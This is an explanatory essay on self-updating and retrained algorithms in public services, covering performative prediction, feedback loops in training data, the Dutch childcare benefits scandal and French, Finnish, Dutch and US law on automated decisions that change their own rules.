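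θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A formula from the paper shows what can happen at the bank. Suppose half of its customers have irregular incomes, and 70 per cent of these customers would default if the bank predicted a 50 per cent default rate for everybody. For each percentage point the bank's prediction for them rises above 50, more expensive loans add 0.2 points to their default rate. The bank first predicts 70 per cent, and 74 per cent default. It retrains and predicts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 75 per cent.

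Five in every hundred of these customers default because of the bank's own pricing, but an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no fault with this model. If the pricing also reduces defaults among customers with regular incomes, the gap between the groups widens.

The performatively optimal model is worse for these customers. It predicts a default rate of about 83 per cent, and about 77 per cent of them default. Its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes the outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. The model is optimal only for the loss that somebody chose. If a public body chose predictive accuracy, it would reward its system for making people's lives more predictable.

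People can also change the data a model uses about them without changing the outcome it predicts. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust features such as the number of open credit lines. Similarly, a claimant who hears that changes of address trigger checks might delay reporting a move, which would leave the office with an outdated address without reducing wrong payments.

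### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε limits how much the data can change when the parameters change. β limits how strongly a change in the data can affect the slope of the loss, which guides training. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. If that factor is 0.5, a distance of 8 shrinks to 4 after one round, 2 after two and 1 after three. At the bank, each round leaves a fifth of the distance.

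If a system's decisions change its data too strongly, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, the office's model might predict either many or few errors among seasonal workers. If it predicts many, the office sends everybody clear instructions and the errors disappear. The next model therefore predicts few errors, so the office stops sending instructions and the errors return. The office would switch back and forth every time it retrained, even though each new model fits the latest data perfectly.

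Settling down is no proof of quality either. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under additional conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together if the data react only weakly. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. With one convenient choice of numbers, a model with parameter θ has a performative risk of −0.25 × θ², so a larger θ is better. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75:

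| Retraining | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −0.25 |
| First | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Second | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0 |

Every step lowers the loss on the latest data, yet the result after release gets worse each time. The example is artificial, and its loss function doesn't correspond to any real public service, but it shows that a system whose updates have become small isn't necessarily working well. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data change in response to a model and using that estimate to choose the parameters, which requires the office to learn more about claimants' behaviour than retraining does.

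Later work has made it easier to reach a stable model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier versions of the model instead of only the last one. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant of retraining that also protects underrepresented groups. Neither approach is enough by itself to make a stable model a good one.

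The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. A benefits office can't rely on this, because a city may demolish housing blocks or a parliament may change the rules between two versions of the model.

### When success spoils the training data

Adam and colleagues (2020) and Vaid and colleagues (2023) used simulations to study a similar problem in hospitals, where a model that works well can corrupt the data used to train its successor. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with low blood pressure, 200 of whom would become critically ill without early treatment. The model flags all 1,000, staff treat them, and only 50 become critically ill.

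The records now show that 5 per cent of patients with low blood pressure become critically ill. If the rate for other patients is 6 per cent, a new model trained on these records will associate low blood pressure with lower risk. Staff who follow it will stop giving these patients early treatment, and 200 of the next 1,000 will become critically ill, including 150 whose emergencies were avoidable. Retraining the model on those cases would then restore the warning.

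The new model would also pass an ordinary accuracy test on the records, because those patients had received the treatment. Recording who received treatment, and when, would help the hospital separate the patient's risk from the effect of care. That may not be enough if staff treat every high-risk patient, since the records would contain no similar untreated patients. The hospital also cannot ethically leave a random group of high-risk patients untreated just to get better data.

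The benefits office has the same problem if it helps people who score high. Suppose it phones them before payment and corrects their income figures with them. Their final claims will contain few errors, and a new model trained on those claims may give them low scores even though they needed the call.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance to about 583,000 households, covering part of what parents pay for registered childcare. From 2013, Toeslagen, the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority, used a risk classification model to select applications and changes for closer examination before payment. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

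The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, each worth points, including the distance between home and childcare. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for manual checks. Toeslagen also said that, in principle, it checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then those with the highest scores below that.

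One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers were nine points apart. The director of Toeslagen said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score alone. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted dual nationals as Dutch if they held Dutch nationality. It had no indicator for lawful residence, although the right to benefit depends on it for many foreign applicants.

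The staff who checked an application could not see why the model had selected it. Payment could stop while staff asked the parents for documents. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. They had to defend themselves without knowing why they were under suspicion.

A missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs could lead the tax authority to reclaim all the benefit it had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. When parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some relationships broke down. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The government had resigned over the scandal that January and promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly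 accused of fraud.

### What the model's learning contributed

Amnesty International and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens both describe the model as a self-learning algorithm. Amnesty argues that it reinforced existing inequalities, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. But neither establishes that learning made the discrimination worse over time.

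A feedback loop is plausible. The model selected applications for staff to check, and Toeslagen added new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the training data. If many of the new examples came from those checks, the data would have overrepresented mistakes by people the model already rated as risky.

However, the documented history of the nationality indicator doesn't look like a runaway loop. The indicator appears in the training records from March 2016, although the tax authority says it had used it since 2013. It disappeared in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications. According to the tax authority, this was because better public information and an improved application form had reduced some kinds of error.

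Selective labels are another possible explanation. A foreign applicant could reach a high score with fewer other warning signs than a Dutch applicant. Among the applications that staff checked, those from foreigners may therefore have been wrong less often, which alone could have made the indicator lose its predictive value. Removing the indicator also doesn't prove that later versions treated foreigners equally, since other indicators may have been related to nationality. To settle this, someone would need to know where each training example came from and compare scores for similar Dutch and foreign applicants across versions.

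The eight scorecards that investigators obtained, dated between March 2016 and April 2019, suggest that Toeslagen used a series of fixed versions. That would make the model a retrained system if an official approved each version, but it is unclear whether anyone did. One way to separate the harm done by updating from other harm is to ask what would have changed if Toeslagen had frozen the version of March 2016:

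| Harm | Main cause | With a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for foreign applicants | Choice of indicator | Would have continued after October 2018 |
| No reasons for staff or parents | Design and office practice | Same |
| Full repayment after small mistakes | Law and its strict interpretation | Same |
| No payment in instalments | Enforcement policy | Same |
| Searches for fraud by nationality | Decisions by staff | Same |

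The searches in the last row took place largely outside the model, although officials sometimes requested its risk scores to supplement a fraud alert. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality discriminatory too.

The model also probably selected too few applications to have caused most of the harm. Toeslagen stopped using it in November 2019. If the model selected 100 applications a month until then, it selected at most about 8,300 in total, far fewer than the number of people who later came forward. This estimate is rough because the monthly number may have been different in earlier years.

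Other inquiries mainly blamed the way officials enforced the rules. The National Ombudsman called Toeslagen's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an advisory committee later concluded that the agency had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. Amnesty itself says that not all the harm in the scandal resulted directly from the discriminatory practices it describes. It also reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, an incentive unrelated to learning.

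The government's account changed. In July 2017 the tax authority told investigators that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks, but in April 2019 the director of Toeslagen said this had been wrong or incomplete. In August 2021 the government argued to Amnesty International that considering Dutch citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, because a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch depends on nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike.

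### Random checks and their cost

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to check some claims at random, whatever their score. The bandit systems described earlier also test uncertain options, but a random sample is easier to explain to claimants and gives every claim the same chance of being checked. Suppose the benefits office makes 100 of its 1,000 monthly checks at random. Since 5 per cent of all claims are wrong, these 100 checks find about five errors.

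If 30 per cent of the claims the model selects contain errors, using the same 100 checks on those claims would have found about 30 errors. The office therefore finds roughly 25 fewer errors a month, a loss of 8 per cent of its total. The loss is probably smaller, because the office would drop the 100 lowest-ranked claims on its list, which are likely to contain fewer errors than the average selection.

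Random checks also burden honest claimants. About 95 of the 100 people in the random sample have done nothing wrong, compared with 70 of every 100 whom the model selects. The office could reduce the burden by examining documents instead of visiting homes, but a lighter check may miss errors that a visit would reveal. If it used light checks for the sample and thorough ones for people with high scores, the model's selections would look more accurate than they are.

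With small samples, it also takes a long time to detect differences in error rates. After a year the office would have about 600 random checks from each half of the city. The margin of error for the difference between north and south would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 but not from one of 6. To reduce the margin to one point, the office would need about 7,300 checks in total, which would take six years at this pace. Comparing smaller groups would take even longer, and the error rates may have changed by then.

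Random checks also can't show how claimants would behave if the office used a different model, and their results reflect any fault in the rules staff use to judge claims. If Toeslagen had checked 100 random applications a month, it could gradually have compared the error rates of Dutch and foreign parents. But its staff would have treated a missing signature as harshly in the random sample as in the applications the model selected.

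## Whether a rule that changes itself can lawfully decide a case

So far the benefits office's formula has mostly chosen whom to check, while officials have decided what claimants receive. Some public bodies also let software make the decision. Vainio and Helin (2023), two Finnish ministry officials, write in *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö* that Finland's tax authority and social insurance institution did this long before parliament passed a general law on automated decisions.

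A public body that uses a self-modifying algorithm must still give reasons, treat like cases alike, and decide by rules that existed beforehand. If the algorithm revises its own rules without supervision, the body may breach all three duties. When no official chose the rule that applied on a given day, nobody can explain why it was the right one, and two people with the same claim may get different answers. Some rules that adjust themselves, however, cause no legal difficulty.

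### Two identical claims a week apart

Imagine a law that gives people on low incomes €400 if their heating costs are "unreasonably high". The benefits office lets a formula decide and pays everyone who scores at least 50:

score = 2 × (heating costs as a percentage of income) + 5 × (number of children)

Every night a program refits the two weights to the results of recent appeals, and the new version takes effect in the morning without anyone approving it. Anna applies on 3 March. She spends 18 per cent of her income on heating and has three children, so she scores 36 + 15 = 51 and gets the money. Maria applies on 10 March with the same figures. By then the weight on heating has fallen from 2 to 1.8, so she scores 32.4 + 15 = 47.4 and the office refuses her claim.

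Maria appeals. The office can cite the law, but "unreasonably high" does not specify a number. The office had to set the limit itself, but no official chose 1.8. On 3 March nobody in the office could have told Maria what the limit would be a week later, and if the office had published the formula that day, it would have been out of date the next morning.

If the office saved the version of 10 March, it can show Maria the calculation, which will be correct. But the calculation doesn't explain why the same heating costs were unreasonably high for Anna and not for Maria. The office's only explanation is that several people with high heating costs lost their appeals in the meantime. They may have lost for reasons unrelated to Maria, such as missing a deadline.

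The week between the two decisions does not by itself make the difference in treatment unlawful. If parliament had tightened the law on 8 March, Maria would have no complaint about equality. An authority can also generally change its own policy if it has a good reason and applies the new policy to everyone from then on. If heating prices had halved that week, a lower weight might have been defensible. Maria's objection is that the office has no reason for the change connected with the purpose of the payment.

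Suppose an official looked at the new weight on 9 March, read the appeal rulings, concluded that they called for a stricter approach and approved the release. Maria would still get nothing, but she would have a reason she could challenge, and a court could examine whether the rulings supported it.

The argument is weaker against update rules whose results anyone can foresee. Many benefits rise each year with a price index, and no official considers whether each new amount is appropriate. Hardly anyone would call this unlawful. The legislature adopted the update rule, the index is public, and claimants can work out next year's payment. The nightly refit, by contrast, depends on appeals that Maria can't see, and nobody can calculate its result in advance. A self-adjusting rule can satisfy the demand for rules set in advance only if somebody with the power to make rules adopted it and the people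 affected can tell roughly what it will do.

### The French ruling of 2018

France's constitutional court considered self-learning algorithms in June 2018. Before a new data protection law came into force, a group of senators challenged its extension of the cases in which a public body may base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) addresses this challenge in paragraphs 65 to 72.

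The senators argued that an authority relying only on an algorithm would give up its judgement of individual situations. Self-learning algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so the authority would no longer know which rules had produced a decision. The French constitution gives the power to make regulations mainly to the prime minister, and the senators objected that the state would be abandoning this power to algorithms that define their own rules. Nothing would guarantee that these rules were lawful. Regulations also have to be public, but nobody could publish these rules because nobody could determine them in advance.

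The court upheld the law but read it narrowly. In paragraph 69 it held that an authority may use an algorithm to assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria the controller has defined in advance. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, here usually the responsible authority. The law did not permit decisions without a legal basis, or under any rules other than the law in force, so the court found that the state had not given up its power to make regulations.

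Paragraph 70 lists further conditions for decisions based solely on an algorithm. The authority must state in the decision that it used one and, on request, explain its main features. If it has to keep the workings secret, it must not use the algorithm as the sole basis. The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which must not rely solely on the algorithm when it reconsiders the case. The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

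In paragraph 71 of its decision, the Conseil constitutionnel held that the controller must have command of the algorithm and of how it develops, so that the controller can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. The Conseil therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the controller cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

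A French Maria would therefore win, since her claim was refused on the formula alone and nobody validated the new weight. But the bar is narrow in two ways. It applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so it doesn't stop an official from consulting a self-modifying system's score when she decides a claim. It also applies only to revisions made without control and validation, so an authority may use a retrained system as the sole basis if it approves each new version and meets the other conditions.

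How much the controller has to validate is open to dispute, but the better reading is that it has to validate the revisions themselves, at least where they can change the outcome of a case. The office might argue that it validated the whole procedure in January, when an official approved the nightly refit. But the bar follows from the duty to explain, and that approval would not help anybody explain the weight of 1.8 in March.

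Paula Forteza, who steered the bill through the French National Assembly, proposed the wording of the duty to explain in an amendment that became part of the law. In her explanatory note to *Amendement n° CL237* (2018), she wrote that the purpose was to prevent automated decisions by algorithms that the administration no longer controls and cannot explain, "such as deep learning algorithms". Deep learning uses models with many layers of parameters. Once trained and frozen, such a model doesn't revise anything, so the bar on self-revision does not apply to it, but it may still fail the duty to explain. A self-adjusting formula with two weights is easy to explain, but the bar applies to it if there is no validation. French law thus has separate tests for opacity and for change, which the Dutch debate often treats as one issue.

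The court stated the bar in its reasoning and declared the provision constitutional without a formal reservation. The lack of a reservation probably makes little practical difference. Under the court's settled case law, reasoning that is necessary to support a ruling binds public authorities as the ruling itself does, and the court cited the bar among its grounds for rejecting the challenge.

### What "sole basis" has meant since

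French university admissions show why the first limit matters. From 2011 a national system called APB assigned applicants to oversubscribed courses that were not allowed to select students. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the algorithm ranked applicants by school district, order of preferences and family situation, and broke ties with a random number. In August 2017 the data protection regulator, CNIL, gave the ministry formal notice to remedy several breaches of the law, one of which was that the procedure was fully automated.

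Four months later, France's highest administrative court ruled that no legal text or principle forbade drawing lots as such, which the ministry had done with random numbers. But the law gave a complete list of permitted criteria, so the ministry could use lots only in exceptional cases, to separate a limited number of candidates. Chance can therefore be compatible with equal treatment when there are too few places and no lawful criterion remains. Maria's office cannot rely on this ruling, because it had no fixed number of payments to share out.

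Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. Universities now rank their own applicants, and a national algorithm combines these rankings with quotas, for example for scholarship holders, to decide the order in which offers go out. The commentary describes this national procedure as not entirely automated, partly because the head of the regional education authority can intervene in cases such as when an applicant has a disability or has received no offer.

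If a possible intervention in some cases is enough to take a whole procedure outside the rules on automated decisions, those rules are easy to avoid. An applicant whose file no regional official ever opens still gets her place in the queue from a computer. This matters less in Parcoursup because people at the universities have examined the applications first. The benefits office could hardly point to a similar human review if it used its formula to decide every claim and merely allowed a manager to step in.

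The 2020 case concerned the algorithms that universities may use to rank applicants. The court upheld a law that restricted access to these algorithms, with the reservation that, once the procedure is over, universities must publish the criteria they used. This lets applicants check how a university treated them, but it would not have satisfied the senators of 2018, who wanted to know the rules beforehand.

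In 2023 the court reviewed a law that allowed software to analyse camera images at large events, including the Paris Olympics. The Conseil constitutionnel's file on that case (2023) lists the 2018 ruling among the precedents on algorithms. The software could only draw staff's attention to certain events, and no decision about a person could rest on its alerts alone. Even so, the court accepted the law partly because it kept the software's development, use and any later changes under constant human control. The French concern with unsupervised change may therefore apply to more than decisions based solely on an algorithm, although the court has not extended the bar beyond such decisions.

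### Finland's law on automated decisions

Finland confines automated decisions to rules that people have written. Its legislators acted after two official watchdogs found, in 2019 and 2021, that automation at the tax authority and the social insurance institution lacked a sufficient legal basis. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, but allows national law to authorise them if that law includes suitable safeguards.

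*Hallinnon automaattinen päätöksenteko* (2021), a paper by the group that drafted the Finnish provisions, starts from the constitutional requirement that public bodies base any exercise of public power on law. It applies this requirement to software and makes the authority responsible for keeping its system within the law. This work led to a new Chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 May 2023 and published in Suomen säädöskokoelma as *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023).

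The chapter covers decisions that conclude a case without a person checking and approving them. An authority may automate such a decision only if nothing in the case calls for case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. The decision must also follow "processing rules" based on the applicable law and on prior consideration. A companion law, in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*, defines these as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to control automatic processing.

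Neither law mentions learning algorithms, but the two conditions together exclude them. Vainio and Helin confirm this, explaining that officials identify standard cases that need no individual judgement and write the rules for processing them, which in practice rules out AI techniques that learn.

Maria's claim would probably fail the first condition, because somebody has to judge whether heating costs are unreasonable for a particular household. If the law gave €400 to everyone who spends more than 15 per cent of their income on heating, a computer could decide, but it would have nothing to learn. Authorities want learning systems mainly for cases where the law leaves room for judgement, and Finland reserves those cases for officials. An official could still record that Maria's costs are unreasonable, and the computer could then calculate the amount and issue the decision.

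The second condition is also stricter than the French one. Suppose training produces the weights 2 and 5, and an official examines them for a month before approving the formula. In France this could satisfy the validation requirement. In Finland it is doubtful whether the official has "drawn up" a rule that she only approved. She might argue that she adopted the weights as her own when she wrote them into the documentation, but that is hard to reconcile with the ministries' view that the law excludes learning techniques. Finnish law thus seems to rule out self-modifying systems, most retrained ones, and even models that never change after training.

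The rest of the legislation makes it possible to trace each decision to a rule and each rule to a person:

- The authority documents its processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how they prevent discrimination and how the system gives reasons. According to Vainio and Helin, it must write this documentation in ordinary language, and programmers then turn it into code.
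- A named person who is responsible for checking that the documents are lawful approves and dates them.
- For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules decided a particular case and at which stages a person took part.
- Before the system goes into service, the authority adopts a *deployment decision* and publishes it online. Each automated decision tells the recipient that a computer made it and where to find the deployment decision.
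- A person can ask for a review free of charge, and an official has to carry it out. The right to a review is not required if the authority simply grants the request and nobody else is a party.

These duties are based on the assumption that rules change only when somebody changes them. Before any change in use, the authority must verify that the system still matches its documentation, so a system refitted nightly would need to be checked every night. If a change means that the authority must reassess whether it may automate the decision at all, it needs a new deployment decision. Vainio and Helin exempt minor technical changes, such as index adjustments. Finland therefore also accepts a figure that changes automatically if everybody can see how it changes.

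The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) says it always bases its automated decisions on legislation or its established practice. Staff have assessed in advance which factors permit automation and which prevent it, and an officer takes over any case that doesn't meet the conditions. Relying on established practice gives past cases some influence over future rules, as in a learning system, but somebody at the agency has to recognise the practice and turn it into a rule.

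A separate government bill for tax and customs, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, departs from the general rules in some respects but keeps their basic conditions for automating a decision, despite the large number of cases in these fields.

Parliament also regulated chatbots that advise the public. An authority must verify the content of the advice in advance, and the chatbot may not produce official decisions. Vainio and Helin think the verification requirement may in practice exclude text from systems such as ChatGPT unless a person checks and approves it first. An agent that rewrites its own notes between conversations would be even less likely to meet the requirement.

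With this approach, Finland gives up possible benefits along with the risks. A well-tested model might judge hardship more consistently than 50 officials do, but it is not allowed to make the final decision on a claim. The law also doesn't make those officials more consistent.

### The Dutch ban that did not come

In the Netherlands, Amnesty International wants a ban on self-learning algorithms in the use phase of important public decisions. As the first section explained, it is unclear whether the ban would cover every trained model or only those that change in use. According to Amnesty, the Dutch cabinet said in 2023 that general legal frameworks already contained the safeguards needed to use algorithms responsibly. Amnesty objected that the cabinet had not named any framework that would remove the harmful effects of self-learning systems.

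Both sides rely on Dutch administrative law, which requires authorities to give sound reasons for their decisions. Amnesty concludes that authorities cannot use opaque self-learning systems for important decisions and that the government should say so clearly. The cabinet could answer that a ban adds nothing if the law already forbids unexplained decisions. A Dutch court could annul Maria's refusal for lack of reasons without defining "self-learning". The duty to give reasons would also cover a static model that nobody understands, which a ban on self-modification would not.

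But that duty helps only people who receive a formal decision, suspect something is wrong and appeal. In the childcare benefits scandal, parents often couldn't find out why they were under suspicion. Amnesty cites the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' view that an authority breaches the duty to give reasons if it uses an algorithm without disclosing and explaining it. Such a breach is hard to challenge because those affected don't know about the algorithm. The government's own algorithm regulator reported in July 2023 that the Netherlands lacked "mature, structural and binding" instruments for monitoring all risky algorithms, which undermines the cabinet's claim that the existing safeguards were enough.

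Amnesty has the stronger case on enforcement but the weaker one on scope. A rule like the French one would answer most of Amnesty's concerns about algorithms that change themselves, because it forbids them from revising their own rules unsupervised while still allowing a trained model that an official has approved and can explain. But the rule would also need to cover decisions based only partly on an algorithm, or it would miss the systems that prompted Amnesty's campaign.

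Events since 2023 have not settled the dispute. According to Amnesty, the cabinet seemed to want to wait for the EU's AI Act before requiring human rights assessments of algorithms, and it also cited the Act when it postponed compulsory registration. Amnesty warned against waiting. The Act is now law, and it regulates systems that keep learning but does not ban them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, Dutch claimants depend largely on the general law that the cabinet considered sufficient.

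### Whether a new weight is a new rule

In the United States, the same problem raises a question of procedure. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency adopting a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Act defines a rule broadly, including any agency statement of general applicability and future effect designed to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must use the same procedure to amend a rule as it used to issue it.

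If a federal agency had adopted the heating formula in this way, the change from 2 to 1.8 would look like an amendment. It applies to every future claimant, and it costs Maria €400. Every version would then need at least 30 days' notice, so the system could not lawfully update itself each night.

The agency could reply that the update rule is the real rule. The public had a chance to comment on the refitting procedure, and each new weight merely applies it. This argument is convincing for a price index, because people can work out how the index will affect them and object, but it is much less convincing for a refit that depends on future appeals. The agency could strengthen its position by publishing limits. If it had announced that the first weight would always stay between 1.95 and 2.05, Maria's score could not have fallen below 50.1, and anyone who thought the range too wide could have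 said so.

The Act also has large exceptions to notice and comment. It exempts matters relating to public benefits, grants and loans, unless another law or the agency's own commitments require the process, and it exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules on an agency's internal procedure. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), a federal appeals court held that instructions on which hospital cases reviewers should examine were mostly procedural and needed no public comment, but that a new standard for judging those cases would have needed it. By this reasoning, an agency would probably not have to consult the public before its system changed whom to check, even where a change to who gets paid would require consultation.

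State law can be stricter. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people. The state had not properly announced that a formula would replace nurses' judgement. The case concerned the introduction of a static algorithm, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when an algorithm changes. But a court that requires notice when a formula first cuts people's care has little reason to waive that requirement for a later version that cuts it just as much.

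### Officials change their practice too

A defender of self-modifying systems can point out that people are inconsistent too. Two officials might decide Anna's and Maria's claims differently on the same morning, and one official might become stricter over a year without noticing. France automated university admissions partly for this reason. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, APB was meant to apply the same criteria to everyone and protect applicants from inconsistent assessments and even favouritism. If the law tolerates gradual change in human practice, it may seem unfair to forbid it in a machine that records every step.

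This objection defeats the claim that any change over time is unequal treatment. It also shows that a fair comparison must include officials' actual record, which is often poor. But it doesn't justify refusing Maria's claim, because unexplained inconsistency is a legal defect whether a person or a program causes it. If an official had refused her after granting Anna's identical claim, Maria could have demanded a reason, and the official's having become stricter would not have counted as one.

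A change is also harder to notice when it affects every case at once. If one of 50 officials becomes stricter, a colleague or supervisor may notice the difference from the other 49. When the formula becomes stricter overnight, it applies to every claimant from the next morning, so someone would have to compare that day's decisions with the previous week's to see the change.

Good records would remove part of the disadvantage. If the office saved every nightly version of the rule, it could tell Maria exactly when the cutoff changed and which appeals changed it. Few officials could explain their own changes of mind so precisely. The office would still have to show that what caused her refusal was also a good reason for it.

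### Systems that only choose whom to check

The French and Finnish rules apply to decisions, and many of the systems in earlier sections don't make decisions in the formal sense. The Finnish chapter covers only the decision that concludes a case. Vainio and Helin state that it does not apply to earlier stages or restrict software that assists an official.

The table shows how each set of rules applies to five systems the benefits office might use. The last column is based on the assumption that Amnesty's ban covers only algorithms that change in use.

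| System | French ruling | Finnish law | Amnesty's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials wrote the formula, which decides alone | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed if no individual judgement is needed | Allowed |
| Training produced the formula, an official approved it, and it decides alone | Allowed if the office can explain it | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Formula refits itself nightly and decides alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
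| Formula refits itself nightly, and an official decides using its score | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Formula refits itself nightly and picks claims for checks | Probably not covered | Not covered | Forbidden if the checks affect people's rights |

Amnesty's proposal reaches further in the last two rows because it includes systems that support any step towards a decision, and Amnesty treats the choice to check someone as a decision. The childcare benefits model would have belonged in the last row if it had updated itself. Neither the French ruling nor the Finnish law would clearly have stopped it, since staff examined the applications it selected.

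European case law has narrowed this gap somewhat. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, the article might still apply to an authority whose officials formally open each investigation but almost always follow the ranking. It covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A home visit or a stop on payments during the check could well qualify, but a letter asking for one payslip probably would not.

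Even where Article 22 applies, it doesn't specifically address self-modification, and a claimant can rely on it only if she knows she was ranked. If the nightly refit moves Maria above the threshold on 10 March and an investigator visits her home, equal treatment law still protects her from selection by ethnicity. But if the system picked her because a weight changed for no good reason, she will probably never receive a decision she could challenge on that ground.

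## Approving changes before they happen

A regulator or public body can protect claimants like Maria earlier by approving the kind and limits of a change before the system makes it. A change approved this way is called a *predetermined change*. The approval sets out which parts of the system may change and by how much, which tests each new version must pass, and what happens if a version fails.

A self-modifying system can run under such a plan. Someone approves the range that all versions must come from, instead of approving each version. How much protection this gives depends on the quality of the limits and the tests.

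### A plan for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office wants to refit its January formula every month and release the new versions automatically. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| What may change | The three weights, once a month |
| Limits | Months since last check: 0.8 to 1.2; fall in income: 0.4 to 0.6; changes of address: 5 to 9 |
| What may not change | The facts used, the objective, the code, and the purpose of choosing claims to check |
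| Accuracy test | In a one-month trial, the share of checks that find a wrong payment is at most one percentage point lower than with the version in service |
| Equality test | No district gets over 10 per cent more checks than under the January version |
| If a version fails | The old version stays; after two failures in a row, updating stops until an official finds the cause |
| Expiry | The approval ends after 12 months |

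For the accuracy test, both versions rank the same month's claims, and each selects 1,000 to check. Suppose 900 claims are on both lists. The office checks those 900, the 100 that only the old version selected and the 100 that only the new version selected, which is 100 more checks than using one version alone. If the old version's 100 include 25 wrong payments and the new version's 100 include 15, the new version finds ten fewer per 1,000 checks, a difference of one percentage point.

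This plan would have blocked the March version described in the first section, because its weight of 0.3 on the fall in income is below the minimum. The claimant who scored 51 in January could score anything from 38 to 60 under the plan, so it doesn't guarantee her the same treatment every month. But an official can see beforehand how much the treatment might vary by trying the eight combinations of highest and lowest weights on last year's claims.

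Narrow limits also slow the response to drift. If the weight on changes of address should fall to 2, the program can lower it only to 5 until someone approves a new plan.

Limits are much harder to write for an agent that edits its own instructions. A rule that it may change at most ten words a month would be useless, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. The office could instead restrict what the agent can do, for example by denying it the access rights to close a claim, or it could have the agent choose from a list of approved instructions.

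### How small losses add up

The accuracy test in this plan is flawed because it compares each new version only with the one before. Suppose 30 per cent of checks find a wrong payment in January. The next version may find 29 per cent, the one after that 28, and after ten approved updates the rate could be down to 20 per cent. The office would then find 100 fewer wrong payments a month, even though every version passed the test.

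Even this assumes that the test measures accuracy perfectly. In reality a harmful update sometimes passes by luck. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty independent harmful updates gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or about 64 per cent.

If only five of the twenty updates are harmful, the chance of approving at least one of them is 23 per cent. The office could keep the risk of approving any of twenty harmful updates below 5 per cent by limiting each test's error rate to 0.25 per cent. It would then need about twice as many test cases to recognise a real improvement as reliably as before.

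Drugs can gradually get worse when each new one only has to be nearly as good as an existing one and then becomes the standard for the next. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that updates under a pre-approved procedure. They judged simulated devices by *sensitivity*, the share of ill people a device identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose.

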